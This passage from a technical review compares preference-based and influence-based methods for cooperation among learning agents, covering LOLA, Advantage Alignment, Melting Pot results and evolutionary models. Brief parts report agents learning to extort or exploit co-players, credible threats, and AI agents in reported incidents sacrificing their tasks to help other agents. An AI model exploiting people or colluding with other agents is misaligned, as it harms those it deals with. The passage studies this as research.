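The second term is a prosocial reward with the fixed weight w = βγb. When βγb = 1, it is the same term an agent would get from training on the sum of both rewards. The third term has a weight that averages to zero, and it contains the conditional part of the rule. This term can still affect what the agent learns, so the researchers overstate their result when they write that learning reduces to summed-reward training in the extreme case of βγb = 1.

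With perfect estimates of expected return, b would be zero, but the researchers argue that it is positive early in training. While the agents are improving, their value functions lag behind and underestimate future rewards, so most actions seem to turn out better than expected. The agents then behave as if they were somewhat prosocial, which keeps them from settling into defection. This bias fades as the estimates catch up. On this account, a selfish objective produces cooperation partly by temporarily acting like an other-regarding preference.

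The argument assumes that returns rise early in training, but in a social dilemma they may fall. For example, payoffs fall from 2.25 to 1 for the two naive learners that start by cooperating half the time. Their value functions would then overestimate future rewards, so b would be negative and the bias would favour competition. The explanation seems more plausible where agents must first learn basic skills that benefit everyone.

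The experiments behind it use InvestESG, a simulation in which companies can spend capital on reducing climate risk and investors choose which companies to fund. The default version has five companies and three investors and covers 100 years. Each company bears the full cost of its spending but shares the benefit with all the others. This creates a dilemma only within a certain range of effectiveness. If spending does too little to reduce the risk, nobody should spend, and if it does enough, a selfish company will spend anyway. The researchers had to make the spending 70 times as effective before agents with different incentives behaved differently.

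Advantage Alignment agents then ended with more total wealth than PPO agents, including PPO agents with an added reward for supporting climate spending. They spent less in total on reducing climate risk, and mostly when the risk was rising. Training PPO agents on the sum of all rewards worked with up to two companies and two investors but failed in larger groups. The researchers suspect that credit assignment becomes too hard when many rewards are added together. Advantage Alignment kept working with up to ten agents, so it cannot be equivalent to summed-reward training. However, the advantage was not the only difference in the main comparison with PPO. The Advantage Alignment agents shared parameters within each role, which made their training more stable, while the PPO agents did not because sharing made them worse.

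### Learning a preference in order to influence

One algorithm belongs to both groups by design. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, give each agent a prosocial weight and let the agent learn it by opponent shaping. In their notation the agents minimise losses, so agent 1 minimises

$$L_1 + c_1 L_2,$$

where c<sub>1</sub> is its weight on the co-player's loss. A positive weight makes the agent cooperative and a negative one makes it hostile. The agents update their policies with SOS, and they update their weights more slowly.

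To update its weight, an agent predicts how its co-player's weight will respond. It assumes that whenever it changes its own weight by some amount, the co-player changes its weight by K times as much, and it estimates K from recent changes. If both weights start at zero, the update to c<sub>1</sub> is proportional to

$$\nabla_1 L_1 \cdot \nabla_1 L_2 + K\,\lVert \nabla_2 L_1 \rVert^2.$$

The first part is negative if what helps the agent hurts its co-player. The second part measures how much the agent would gain from its co-player's goodwill, scaled by how much goodwill it expects in return.

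In one round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, with both players cooperating half the time, this comes to −5.25 + 12.25K. The agent therefore starts to care about its co-player only if it expects the co-player to return more than 3/7 of any extra concern. The same threshold applies to reciprocity in moves. The analysis of LOLA showed that a naive co-player starts learning to cooperate when the agent cooperates half the time and its probability of cooperating is higher after cooperation than after defection by more than 3/7.

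Qiao and colleagues tested the method in six small games, running each algorithm 100 times. The table lists the two players' average rewards and the weights they learned.

| Game | Learned weights | With learned preferences | With LOLA | With SOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem game | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.24, 0.26 | −1.31, −1.31 | 0.02, −0.02 |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0.61, 0.65 | −1.00, −1.00 | −1.00, −1.00 | −1.00, −1.00 |
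| Matching pennies | −0.04, −0.04 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ultimatum game | 1.49, 1.40 | 5.66, 4.33 | 6.98, 2.89 | 7.01, 2.81 |
| Stackelberg game | 3.18, 2.05 | 3.00, 2.00 | 2.02, 0.97 | 2.02, 0.97 |
| Stag hunt | 9.26, 9.24 | 3.99, 3.99 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.90 |

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used, a weight of 1/2 on the co-player's reward already makes cooperation the better move in every round, whatever the co-player does. The learned weights of 0.61 and 0.65 are therefore high enough to produce unconditional cooperation. LOLA and SOS agents earned the same rewards while giving no weight to each other's, so an observer could not tell from the rewards alone which kind of agent was playing.

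Agents did about as well with both weights fixed at 1 as with learned weights in the tandem game, the prisoner's dilemma, the Stackelberg game and the stag hunt. The main benefit of learning the weights is that the designer does not have to choose a weight for each game. In 1,000 random two-player games, the total reward averaged 2.84 with learned preferences and 2.57 with LOLA, both well below the reference value of 3.47.

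A test with fixed weights in the ultimatum game shows how a preference can itself be a means of influence. Qiao and colleagues gave the responder, who can refuse an 8–2 split, a weight of −1 on the proposer's payoff. Accepting 8–2 is then worth 2 − 8 = −6 to the responder and refusing is worth 0, so it refuses. The proposer, with a weight of 1 on the responder's payoff, offered equal shares, and both earned 5. A purely selfish proposer that expected the refusal would also offer equal shares. With the hostile preference, the responder earns more than the roughly 2.8 it gets under LOLA or SOS, because its threat to refuse is credible.

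Still, a learned weight does not serve only the agent's own gain, because the agent judges each update by its current objective, which already includes its weight on the co-player's reward. A weight that arose because it was useful to the agent can therefore help to produce a larger one. In the stag hunt, both agents ended up weighting each other's rewards about nine times as heavily as their own.

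The method also depends on the co-player having a similar weight to adjust. Without one, the co-player shows no change in concern for the agent to observe. Against such a co-player in the stag hunt, the agent became hostile and settled for hunting hare. In the tandem game, a LOLA agent exploited the agent's concern for its co-player. The method also needs the co-player's losses and gradients, and its linear model of mutual concern may not extend beyond two players.

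### Four criteria

Four properties of the algorithms seem promising for drawing a sharp line between the groups, if one exists: whose welfare the objective contains, whether the agent's cooperation depends on its co-player's, whether the agent models how its co-player will change, and whether the designer alters the reward or the learning rule.

| Method | Place in the review | Welfare in the objective | Conditional cooperation | Models co-player's change | What the designer alters |
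|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial reward, SVO | Preferences | Own and co-players' | Not at high weights | No | Reward |
| Inequity aversion | Preferences | Own, minus a penalty for gaps | Yes, through guilt | No | Reward |
| Gifting | Preferences | Own | Only if learned | No | Available actions |
| D3C | Preferences | Own and shares of others' | No | No | Reward |
| CCC | Influence | Both, but only to train the cooperative policy | Yes | No | Rule for switching policies |
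| Imitation | Influence | Own, minus a penalty for unequal niceness | Yes | No | Reward |
| LOLA, SOS | Influence | Own | Yes, if learned | Yes, one step | Learning rule |
| M-FOS | Influence | Own | Yes, often as extortion | Yes, by trial and error | Time span of learning |
| LIO | Influence | Own | Payments depend on actions | Yes, one step | Learning rule and co-player's reward |
| Social influence | Influence | Own, plus a bonus for influence | Not necessarily | No, only its actions | Reward |
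| Advantage Alignment | Later work | Own | Yes | Indirectly | Learning rule |
| Reciprocators | Later work | Own, and co-player's as repayment | Yes | No | Reward |
| Learned preferences | Later work | Own and co-player's | Through the weights | Yes | Both |

The welfare criterion comes closest to matching the review's division. Of the ten entries under other-regarding preferences, it excludes only the two on gifting, whose agents care only about their own rewards. It sorts the other-influence entries less clearly. CCC uses a cooperative policy that its designer trained on both players' rewards, and the bonuses for imitation and social influence concern neither player's welfare.

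Whether cooperation is conditional is a less reliable way to separate the groups, because a guilty agent has other-regarding preferences but cooperates only with cooperators. Conditionality also depends on the game as much as on the agent, since a prosocial weight of 1 makes cooperation unconditional in the standard prisoner's dilemma but not in every stag hunt.

Whether an algorithm takes a co-player's learning into account is a clear criterion, but only five of the ten entries under other-influence meet it: LOLA, SOS, LIO, M-FOS and cooperative learning, which extends shaping to groups. The other five respond to what a co-player does, or reward the agent for affecting it, without considering what it will learn.

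The last criterion would move imitation and social influence into the preferences group. Du and colleagues come close to using it when they describe co-player shaping as a rare departure from the usual practice of adding intrinsic rewards. But the same method can often be written as a change to either the reward or the learning rule. For example, adding w times the co-player's reward to the agent's reward has the same expected effect on a policy gradient as adding w times the co-player's advantage to the learning rule. Whether the agent has other-regarding preferences should not depend on which version the programmer chose.

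The two groups also overlap in the review's two smaller types, reputation and contracts. One reputation method penalises an agent when its contribution differs from the group's average, and Du and colleagues note that its formula is analogous to inequity aversion. RUSP, a contract method, randomises the shares of each other's rewards that agents receive and leaves them uncertain about those shares. Both features seem to help agents learn to reciprocate, so a method based on sharing rewards produces conditional cooperation.

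### What "fixed co-players" could mean

The review's definition of other-influence refers to the future behaviour of "fixed co-players". If this means co-players whose policies do not change, the definition excludes LOLA, which is designed to influence a changing policy, as well as SOS, LIO and M-FOS. Du and colleagues introduce the shaping methods as taking co-players' learning into account, so they almost certainly did not intend this exclusion.

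The word may instead mean that the agent keeps meeting the same co-players. LOLA then fits the definition, which also separates other-influence from reputation, where how an agent treats one partner affects how others treat it later. The review does not specify which meaning applies, but the second is easier to reconcile with its list.

Smit and Santos (2024) study cooperation of this second kind in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*. One agent, the donor, can give up c units of reward to give another agent b units, where b is larger than c. An observer then judges the donor good or bad by a fixed social norm, and everyone learns the verdict. Under the stern judging norm, for example, a donor is judged good for helping a good agent or refusing a bad one, and bad for doing the reverse. Donors see the recipient's reputation and whether the recipient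 belongs to their own group.

The agents are independent Q-learners with unchanged payoffs, so they neither care about others nor model anyone's learning. When an agent receives a donation, it credits the benefit to the last action it took as a donor. It can therefore learn that giving is worthwhile, even though the return benefit comes from a third party. If a donor always receives that benefit one step later, and nobody makes mistakes, giving is worthwhile when γb ≥ c. The threshold for γ is c/b, which is also the weight a prosocial donor would need and the value of (T − R)/(R − S) when both players can donate.

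Smit and Santos found that the agents could learn to cooperate fairly, but under fewer norms than an analysis of stable strategies had indicated. When the benefit was small compared with the cost, some agents had to be cooperative from the start. Agents that learn to cooperate this way have the same motive as a selfish agent facing tit-for-tat. If the only difference is that the selfish agent meets the same co-player repeatedly, then other-influence and reputation differ in how the agent is repaid, and both differ from other-regarding preferences in why the agent gives.

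### Other ways to divide the methods

Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, offers a division that suits the awkward cases better. He distinguishes two ways of extending preferences beyond self-interest. In the first, people have stable preferences about things like status, inequality or social welfare. In the second, their preferences depend on the situation, so they may make sacrifices to help someone who has been kind or to harm someone who has been unkind. He treats reciprocity in repeated interactions as a separate question, since selfish people can also have reason to reciprocate.

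Applied to learning agents, this gives three categories. Prosocial reward, social value orientation and inequity aversion use stable preferences. Reciprocators have preferences that depend on how the co-player has treated them. Imitation is similar, but it aims to match the co-player's niceness, not to benefit or harm the co-player. LOLA, M-FOS and LIO leave the agent selfish. Advantage Alignment belongs with them because of its objective, though its learning rule resembles a Reciprocator's. Social influence still fits none of the three categories.

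In their survey, Fatima and colleagues divide the field by how agents learn, covering evolutionary learning (in which successful strategies spread through a population), reinforcement learning and best-response learning. This puts nearly all the algorithms discussed here in one class, so it cannot replace the distinction between preferences and influence. But it shows that the distinction may apply at more than one level. In Du and colleagues' "evolving motivations" method, agents learn by reinforcement from a reward that includes a social term, while an evolutionary process adjusts that term. Cooperation emerged in a version with selection between groups, where agents have other-regarding preferences because groups with such preferences did better.

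Similarly, even a selfish designer can have reason to make their agent prosocial, as in Peysakhovich and Lerer's stag hunt. Mu and colleagues' distinction between intrinsic and external motivations for cooperation does not settle such a case either, because the agent's concern for its partner is intrinsic, while the designer may have added it to influence the partner.

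## How each group fares against co-players that do not share its method

In most experiments so far, agents played copies of themselves or a learner chosen by the researchers. A deployed agent will also meet unfamiliar agents, some of them designed to be selfish. Whether a self-interested designer would adopt a method depends largely on how well an agent using it does with unfamiliar agents.

### How selfish players exploit an altruist

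In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a prosocial weight w above 2/3 cooperates whatever its co-player does. A selfish co-player therefore learns to defect, which earns it 5 instead of 3 and leaves the altruist with 0. The altruist still does better by its own objective if it keeps cooperating. At w = 1, for example, that objective is 0 + 5 = 5 if it cooperates and 1 + 1 = 2 if it defects.

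Now suppose that a share x of a large population are altruists, the rest are selfish, and players meet at random for a single round. An altruist averages 3x and a selfish player 1 + 4x, so the selfish player is ahead by 1 + x, a gap that grows as altruists become more common.

Altruists can do better than selfish players only if they meet one another more often than they would by chance. Suppose a fraction r of players always meet their own type and the rest meet someone at random. When altruists are rare, they average about 3r and selfish players about 1, so altruism spreads if r is above 1/3. When almost everyone is an altruist, altruists average about 3 and a selfish player averages 5 − 4r, so the selfish player does worse only if r is above 1/2.

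### Prosocial agents in Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test of how agents perform with unfamiliar co-players. Researchers first train a group of agents in a game, then replace some of them with bots the group has never played with and measure the average return of the remaining members. Neither the agents nor the bots learn during the test. The bots are trained separately, often with special rewards that make them, for example, clean a river only when others clean.

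Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms (A3C, V-MPO and OPRE), each in a selfish and a prosocial version. The prosocial agents maximised the average reward of the whole group. The table gives returns averaged over the three algorithms.

| Game and company | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, own group of 16 | 16.2 | 60.3 |
| Commons Harvest, 14 agents and 2 greedy bots | 16.1 | 21.5 |
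| Commons Harvest, 10 agents and 6 greedy bots | 16.4 | 9.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, own group of 8 | 7.2 | 20.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 6 agents and 2 defectors | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 1 agent and 7 cooperators | 26.8 | 5.7 |
| Clean Up, own group of 7 | 0.0 | 99.4 |
| Clean Up, 4 agents and 3 free riders | 0.0 | 16.9 |

In Commons Harvest, two greedy bots among 16 players eliminated most of the benefit of restraint, and with six bots the prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones. The bots also fired their beams often, so the prosocial agents suffered from attacks as well as over-harvesting.

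Over the whole suite, the prosocial agents scored lower than their selfish counterparts. Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents learn only cooperative strategies during training, so defectors can exploit them later. This fits the results with defectors and greedy bots, but it doesn't explain the result with bots that cooperate unconditionally. A lone prosocial agent among seven of these bots had nobody to exploit it, yet it earned only 5.7, about a quarter of what it earned in its own group. In this game, players walk around and choose when to interact. An agent trained on the average reward of eight players has little reason to seek encounters that are profitable for itself, which may account for the low score.

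Division of labour is another cause. The test draws each agent at random from the trained group, so a group that relies on two specialised cleaners may be tested without either. Leibo and colleagues check for this by filling every place with copies of one agent. In Clean Up, prosocial agents then averaged only 17.0, almost the same as with three free riders, so much of their loss in that game may have come from specialisation. In Commons Harvest, copies of one prosocial agent still averaged 53.6, so the loss in that game came from playing with strangers.

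Clean Up also provides the strongest case for prosocial reward. Selfish agents earned nothing in their own groups, and Leibo and colleagues report that only the prosocial versions learned to do significantly better than random. The bots also usually earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones, although this doesn't benefit the designer of the prosocial agents.

These figures come from a single training run for each algorithm and game, so small differences mean little. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite from about 85 test scenarios to more than 250 and trained their baseline agents three times in each game. They also suggest measuring what happens to the bots, because this may indicate how trained agents would affect people.

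*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) describes a competition in which outside teams submitted agents for four of the games, including Clean Up and the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers tested entries from 23 teams in 51 unseen scenarios, and eight teams beat the best earlier baseline. The successful entries included hand-written rules, reward shaping, cooperative learning methods, and combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning, so no single approach was clearly best.

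An agent can score well in Melting Pot without cooperating. The score measures only the returns of the agents under test, and in some of the original scenarios the best policy is to exploit the bots. Trivedi and colleagues chose scenarios in which an agent can reach its goals while promoting everyone's welfare, but an agent may still find a selfish way to score well. *Beyond the high score* (2025) therefore examines the prosocial abilities of agent populations as well as their scores.

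### Which preferences survive selection

If designers copy the agents that earn the most, reward functions undergo a form of natural selection. Biologists have studied the same process in animals, which evolve internal rewards and learn some of their behaviour from them.

*Learning to cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2016) models this in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Players stay in the same pair for life. They learn from inherited internal rewards, one for each of the four outcomes, but their number of offspring depends on the actual payoffs. The paper first compares four types of player, which differ in whether they experience each outcome as a reward (+) or a punishment (−).

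| Type | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the player defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | + | − | + | 0 |
| Other-regard | + | + | − | − |
| Selfish | − | − | + | + |
| Manipulator | + | − | + | − |

The names can mislead, because the Realistic type, not the Selfish type, resembles a naive learner. The Realistic type learns from rewards with the same signs as its own payoffs, while the Selfish type gets a negative reward for cooperating even when cooperation benefits it.

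Two players can settle only on an outcome that punishes neither of them. A Selfish player therefore learns to defect against an Other-regard player, which keeps cooperating and loses c every round. Two Realistic players can settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. They can keep cooperating because this learning rule strengthens any action that earns a positive reward, without comparing it to what the other action would have earned. The policy-gradient learners described earlier make that comparison and drift towards defection, so the results may not carry over to them.

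Each of the other types can invade a population of Other-regard players. Other-regard players survive only alongside Realistic ones, and only if a Realistic player is more likely to learn mutual cooperation with them than with its own type. If these probabilities are q<sub>RO</sub> and q<sub>RR</sub>, an Other-regard player can invade a Realistic population when

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1-q_{RR}}{q_{RO}-q_{RR}}.$$

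For example, if two Realistic players learn to cooperate half the time and a mixed pair does so 80% of the time, b must be more than 5/3 of c. The altruist still loses c when its partner learns to exploit it, but it makes up for this by getting other partners to cooperate, as the prosocial agent did in Peysakhovich and Lerer's stag hunt.

The Selfish type is not evolutionarily stable either. Realistic players learn to defect against it, so they lose nothing to it, and they sometimes cooperate with one another.

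Dridi and Akçay then let all four internal rewards evolve freely. Two types of player did well. One type valued mutual cooperation but disliked being exploited, and so cooperated conditionally. The other type was Selfish, and the population was in this state about 15–20% of the time. Results were similar in games of 50 and 150 rounds, but in games of ten rounds the Selfish type was the most common, because conditional cooperators did not learn to defect against it quickly enough.

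In a final set of simulations, the internal reward was the player's own payoff plus evolving social terms. When b was only a little larger than c, players evolved to value their partner's success negatively. When b was much larger, they evolved a concern for the partner that grows with their own payoff. This resembles Advantage Alignment, which weights the co-player's advantage according to how well the agent itself has recently done. The concern did not increase mutual cooperation. Mutual defection became rarer mostly because one player cooperated while the other defected.

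Other studies of selection seem to disagree about whether it favours selfishness. *Evolutionary Instability of Selfish Learning in Repeated Games* (McAvoy and colleagues, 2022) found that learners who maximise only their own payoff are unstable in most of the classic two-player repeated games, and that selection favours learning rules with social preferences. In the "evolving motivations" work that Du and colleagues list (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), selection on individual returns did not lead to cooperation, which emerged when a whole group shared one evolved reward function and selection acted on the group's total return.

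Differences in who benefits from an agent's concern for others can explain these results. In a lasting pair, a partner that learns to cooperate benefits the agent that taught it, so selection on individuals can favour some concern for others. Dridi and Akçay find that this concern does best when it is conditional. In a larger group with changing members, most of the benefit goes to others, including selfish players. Selection on groups corrects this because everyone in a group shares the same preference, which is like setting r close to 1 in the calculation above. Dridi and Akçay cite earlier theory consistent with this, in which concern for others can be stable if players can observe each other's preferences, but selection otherwise favours preferences that match a player's own payoff. A long interaction helps because players' behaviour reveals their preferences.

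### What influence requires of a stranger

Reciprocity protects an agent from exploitation, but it gives a selfish stranger a reason to cooperate only if the two are likely to meet again. Suppose that after each round a player keeps its tit-for-tat partner with probability ρ and otherwise gets a new one that starts by cooperating. A defector then faces retaliation only if its partner is still there, so a single defection does not pay if

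$$\gamma\rho \ge \frac{2}{3}.$$

At γ = 0.9, ρ must be at least 0.74, which means that partners stay together for almost four rounds on average.

The algorithms that shape learning also need a co-player that learns. LOLA adds its shaping term whether or not the co-player learns. For example, a LOLA agent might play tit-for-tat against a co-player that always cooperates and never learns. The naive gradient for cooperating after cooperation is then −2, and the shaping term adds 2η, by the formulas given earlier for LOLA. With a look-ahead rate η above 1, the agent keeps rewarding its co-player for cooperation it would have received anyway, giving up 2 per round. With a lower rate, it learns to defect, which is the selfish best reply here but would end cooperation with a co-player that did learn.

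An unfamiliar co-player that doesn't learn can still be influenced within an episode. In one Melting Pot scenario for Clean Up, five trained agents play with two bots that clean only while at least two others are cleaning. Prosocial agents averaged 205.6 and selfish ones 89.9. The prosocial agents' objective doesn't include influencing others, but some of them cleaned, which presumably led the bots to clean too.

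Reciprocating co-players do not always deter defection. In two prisoner's dilemma scenarios, a single trained agent joins seven bots that cooperate at first and then retaliate for the rest of the episode. Selfish agents averaged 44.1 when the bots overlooked one defection and 29.2 when they overlooked none. Prosocial agents averaged about 8.7 in both. Stricter bots thus reduced the gain from selfishness but did not remove it. One reason may be that the bots punish everyone, including other bots, so the defector suffers only part of the harm from retaliation.

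Influencing co-players also takes more computation in large groups. If each of N agents models how every other one learns, the group needs N(N − 1) models, which is 2 for a pair, 56 for eight players (a typical number in Melting Pot) and 240 for the 16 players of Commons Harvest. These predictions depend on one another, because each co-player's learning depends on everyone else's. A prosocial agent only has to add up the others' rewards, provided it can observe or estimate them. Most tests of LOLA and its successors involved two players, but Advantage Alignment, which avoids the separate predictions, has worked in larger groups.

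An agent that can teach an unfamiliar co-player to cooperate can often also teach it to accept a bad deal, as M-FOS did with naive learners. Trivedi and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that can credibly promise to keep a peaceful agreement may also be able to make credible threats. A designer might therefore adopt such a method for their own benefit and leave the people who deal with the agent worse off.

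When an unfamiliar agent cooperates, observers also have to work out why. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* gives the example of an agent that cooperates with a copy of itself. If the copy's reward is then opposed to its own, the agent should keep cooperating if it cares about the group for the group's sake, but stop if it cooperated only because the two shared goals. In recent security incidents, OpenAI's agents appeared to give up their own chances of completing a task to help other agents, but the public evidence does not show which motive they had.

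Perrault and Wilder propose experiments that change one motive at a time. For example, an experimenter can vary whether the other agent will find out about a decision. If nothing else about that agent changes, its welfare should matter equally in both conditions, so any change in behaviour suggests that the deciding agent expects repayment. They ran such experiments on current language models in a simulated economy, where each model must earn credits to pay for its upkeep. Different models cooperated for different reasons. But framing the task differently could change a model's behaviour dramatically, so the findings may not predict what the same models would do elsewhere.

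### When altruism weakens a threat

A designer might try to combine the two groups by giving a reciprocating agent some concern for its co-player. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark argued in *Altruism Within the Family Reconsidered* (1988) that altruism can make cooperation harder to sustain, because a player that cares about its co-player may be unwilling to punish it.

The standard prisoner's dilemma shows when this happens. Suppose that both players put a weight w on each other's payoff and cooperate until someone defects, after which both defect permanently. Defecting then gains 5 − (3 + 3w) at once and later costs 2 + 2w per round. Cooperation holds if

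$$\gamma \ge \frac{2-3w}{4-w}.$$

The players need a discount factor of at least 1/2 at w = 0, but only 1/3 at w = 1/4. A little altruism helps because it reduces the temptation to defect.

Above w = 1/4, the game becomes hawk-dove, so neither player would go through with permanent mutual defection. One punishment that both players would still carry out is the mixed equilibrium of hawk-dove, in which each cooperates with probability (4w − 1)/(1 + w). With this punishment the condition becomes

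$$\gamma \ge \frac{1+w}{4-w}.$$

| Weight on the co-player's payoff | Punishment | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mutual defection | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | Mutual defection | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | Mixed equilibrium | 0.43 |
| Just below 2/3 | Mixed equilibrium | 0.50 |
| Above 2/3 | None needed | 0 |

As w rises from 1/4 towards 2/3, the punishment weakens faster than the temptation. Two players with w just below 2/3 need as much patience as two selfish players.

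The argument requires that the players be altruistic enough to give up the threat but not altruistic enough to cooperate without one, and that they lack a better punishment. If they can agree that whoever defects first must afterwards cooperate while the other defects, both will go along with it, because this is also an equilibrium of hawk-dove. At w = 1/2, the required discount factor then falls to 0.2. However, two learning agents would have to find this arrangement by trial and error and remember who defected first.

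The players must also be free to change their policies. Lerer and Peysakhovich's amTFT agent punishes co-players even though the prosocial reward that trains its cooperative policy would never favor punishment. It does so because its designers fixed the rule for switching policies in advance. An agent that kept learning from a prosocial reward would probably learn not to punish.

Guilt avoids the problem because it reduces greed but leaves defection as the best reply to a defector. The threat of retaliation therefore stays credible, and the discount factor required for cooperation, (2 − 5β)/(4 − 5β) for a guilt weight of β, falls from 1/2 to zero as β rises from 0 to 0.4. When Dridi and Akçay let internal rewards evolve freely in simulations, mutual defection had the highest reward on average and being exploited had the lowest, so these players also had no reluctance to retaliate.

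### Comparisons on the same task

Scores from different papers are a poor basis for ranking the two groups because the tasks are rarely the same. The penalty for losing a coin in the Coin Game is 2 in some studies and 3 in another. Studies of Clean Up have used two to seven players, and only some include a penalty beam.

There are few direct comparisons, and most, such as the one between LIO and inequity aversion in Clean Up, test each method only with co-players that use the same method. Four of the experiments described above gave both groups the same task with selfish or exploitative co-players, namely Pong with CCC and amTFT, the negotiation game and Commons Harvest with Advantage Alignment, and Trust-and-Split with language models. In all four, the conditional agents did better than the altruists against these co-players. But the altruists in Pong and the two bargaining games gave full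 weight to everyone's reward, which made them the easiest kind to exploit. None of these three experiments included guilt, which would have been a fairer comparison. In each case, the researchers were also testing a conditional method that they had developed or favoured.

In Piche and colleagues' results for Trust-and-Split, a self-interested designer would choose a greedy model, because it earns more than a model trained on summed rewards against either kind of co-player. When the co-player is trained on summed rewards, switching from summed rewards to greed raises the model's own reward by only 0.7 but lowers the other player's reward by 32.4.

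Advantage Alignment earns 41.6 against itself, where a greedy model would earn 30.0, so a designer surrounded by such models should use one too. Against a greedy model it earns 26.2, slightly less than the 27.5 that another greedy model would earn. If a share x of the population uses Advantage Alignment and the rest are greedy, the method pays when

$$41.6x + 26.2(1-x) > 30.0x + 27.5(1-x),$$

which is true once x exceeds about 10%. The first designers to adopt it would lose a little, and the later ones would gain. This calculation assumes that the greedy models have stopped learning. Since a selfish model can learn to cooperate by training against an Advantage Alignment model, even the first adopters might profit if their co-players kept learning.
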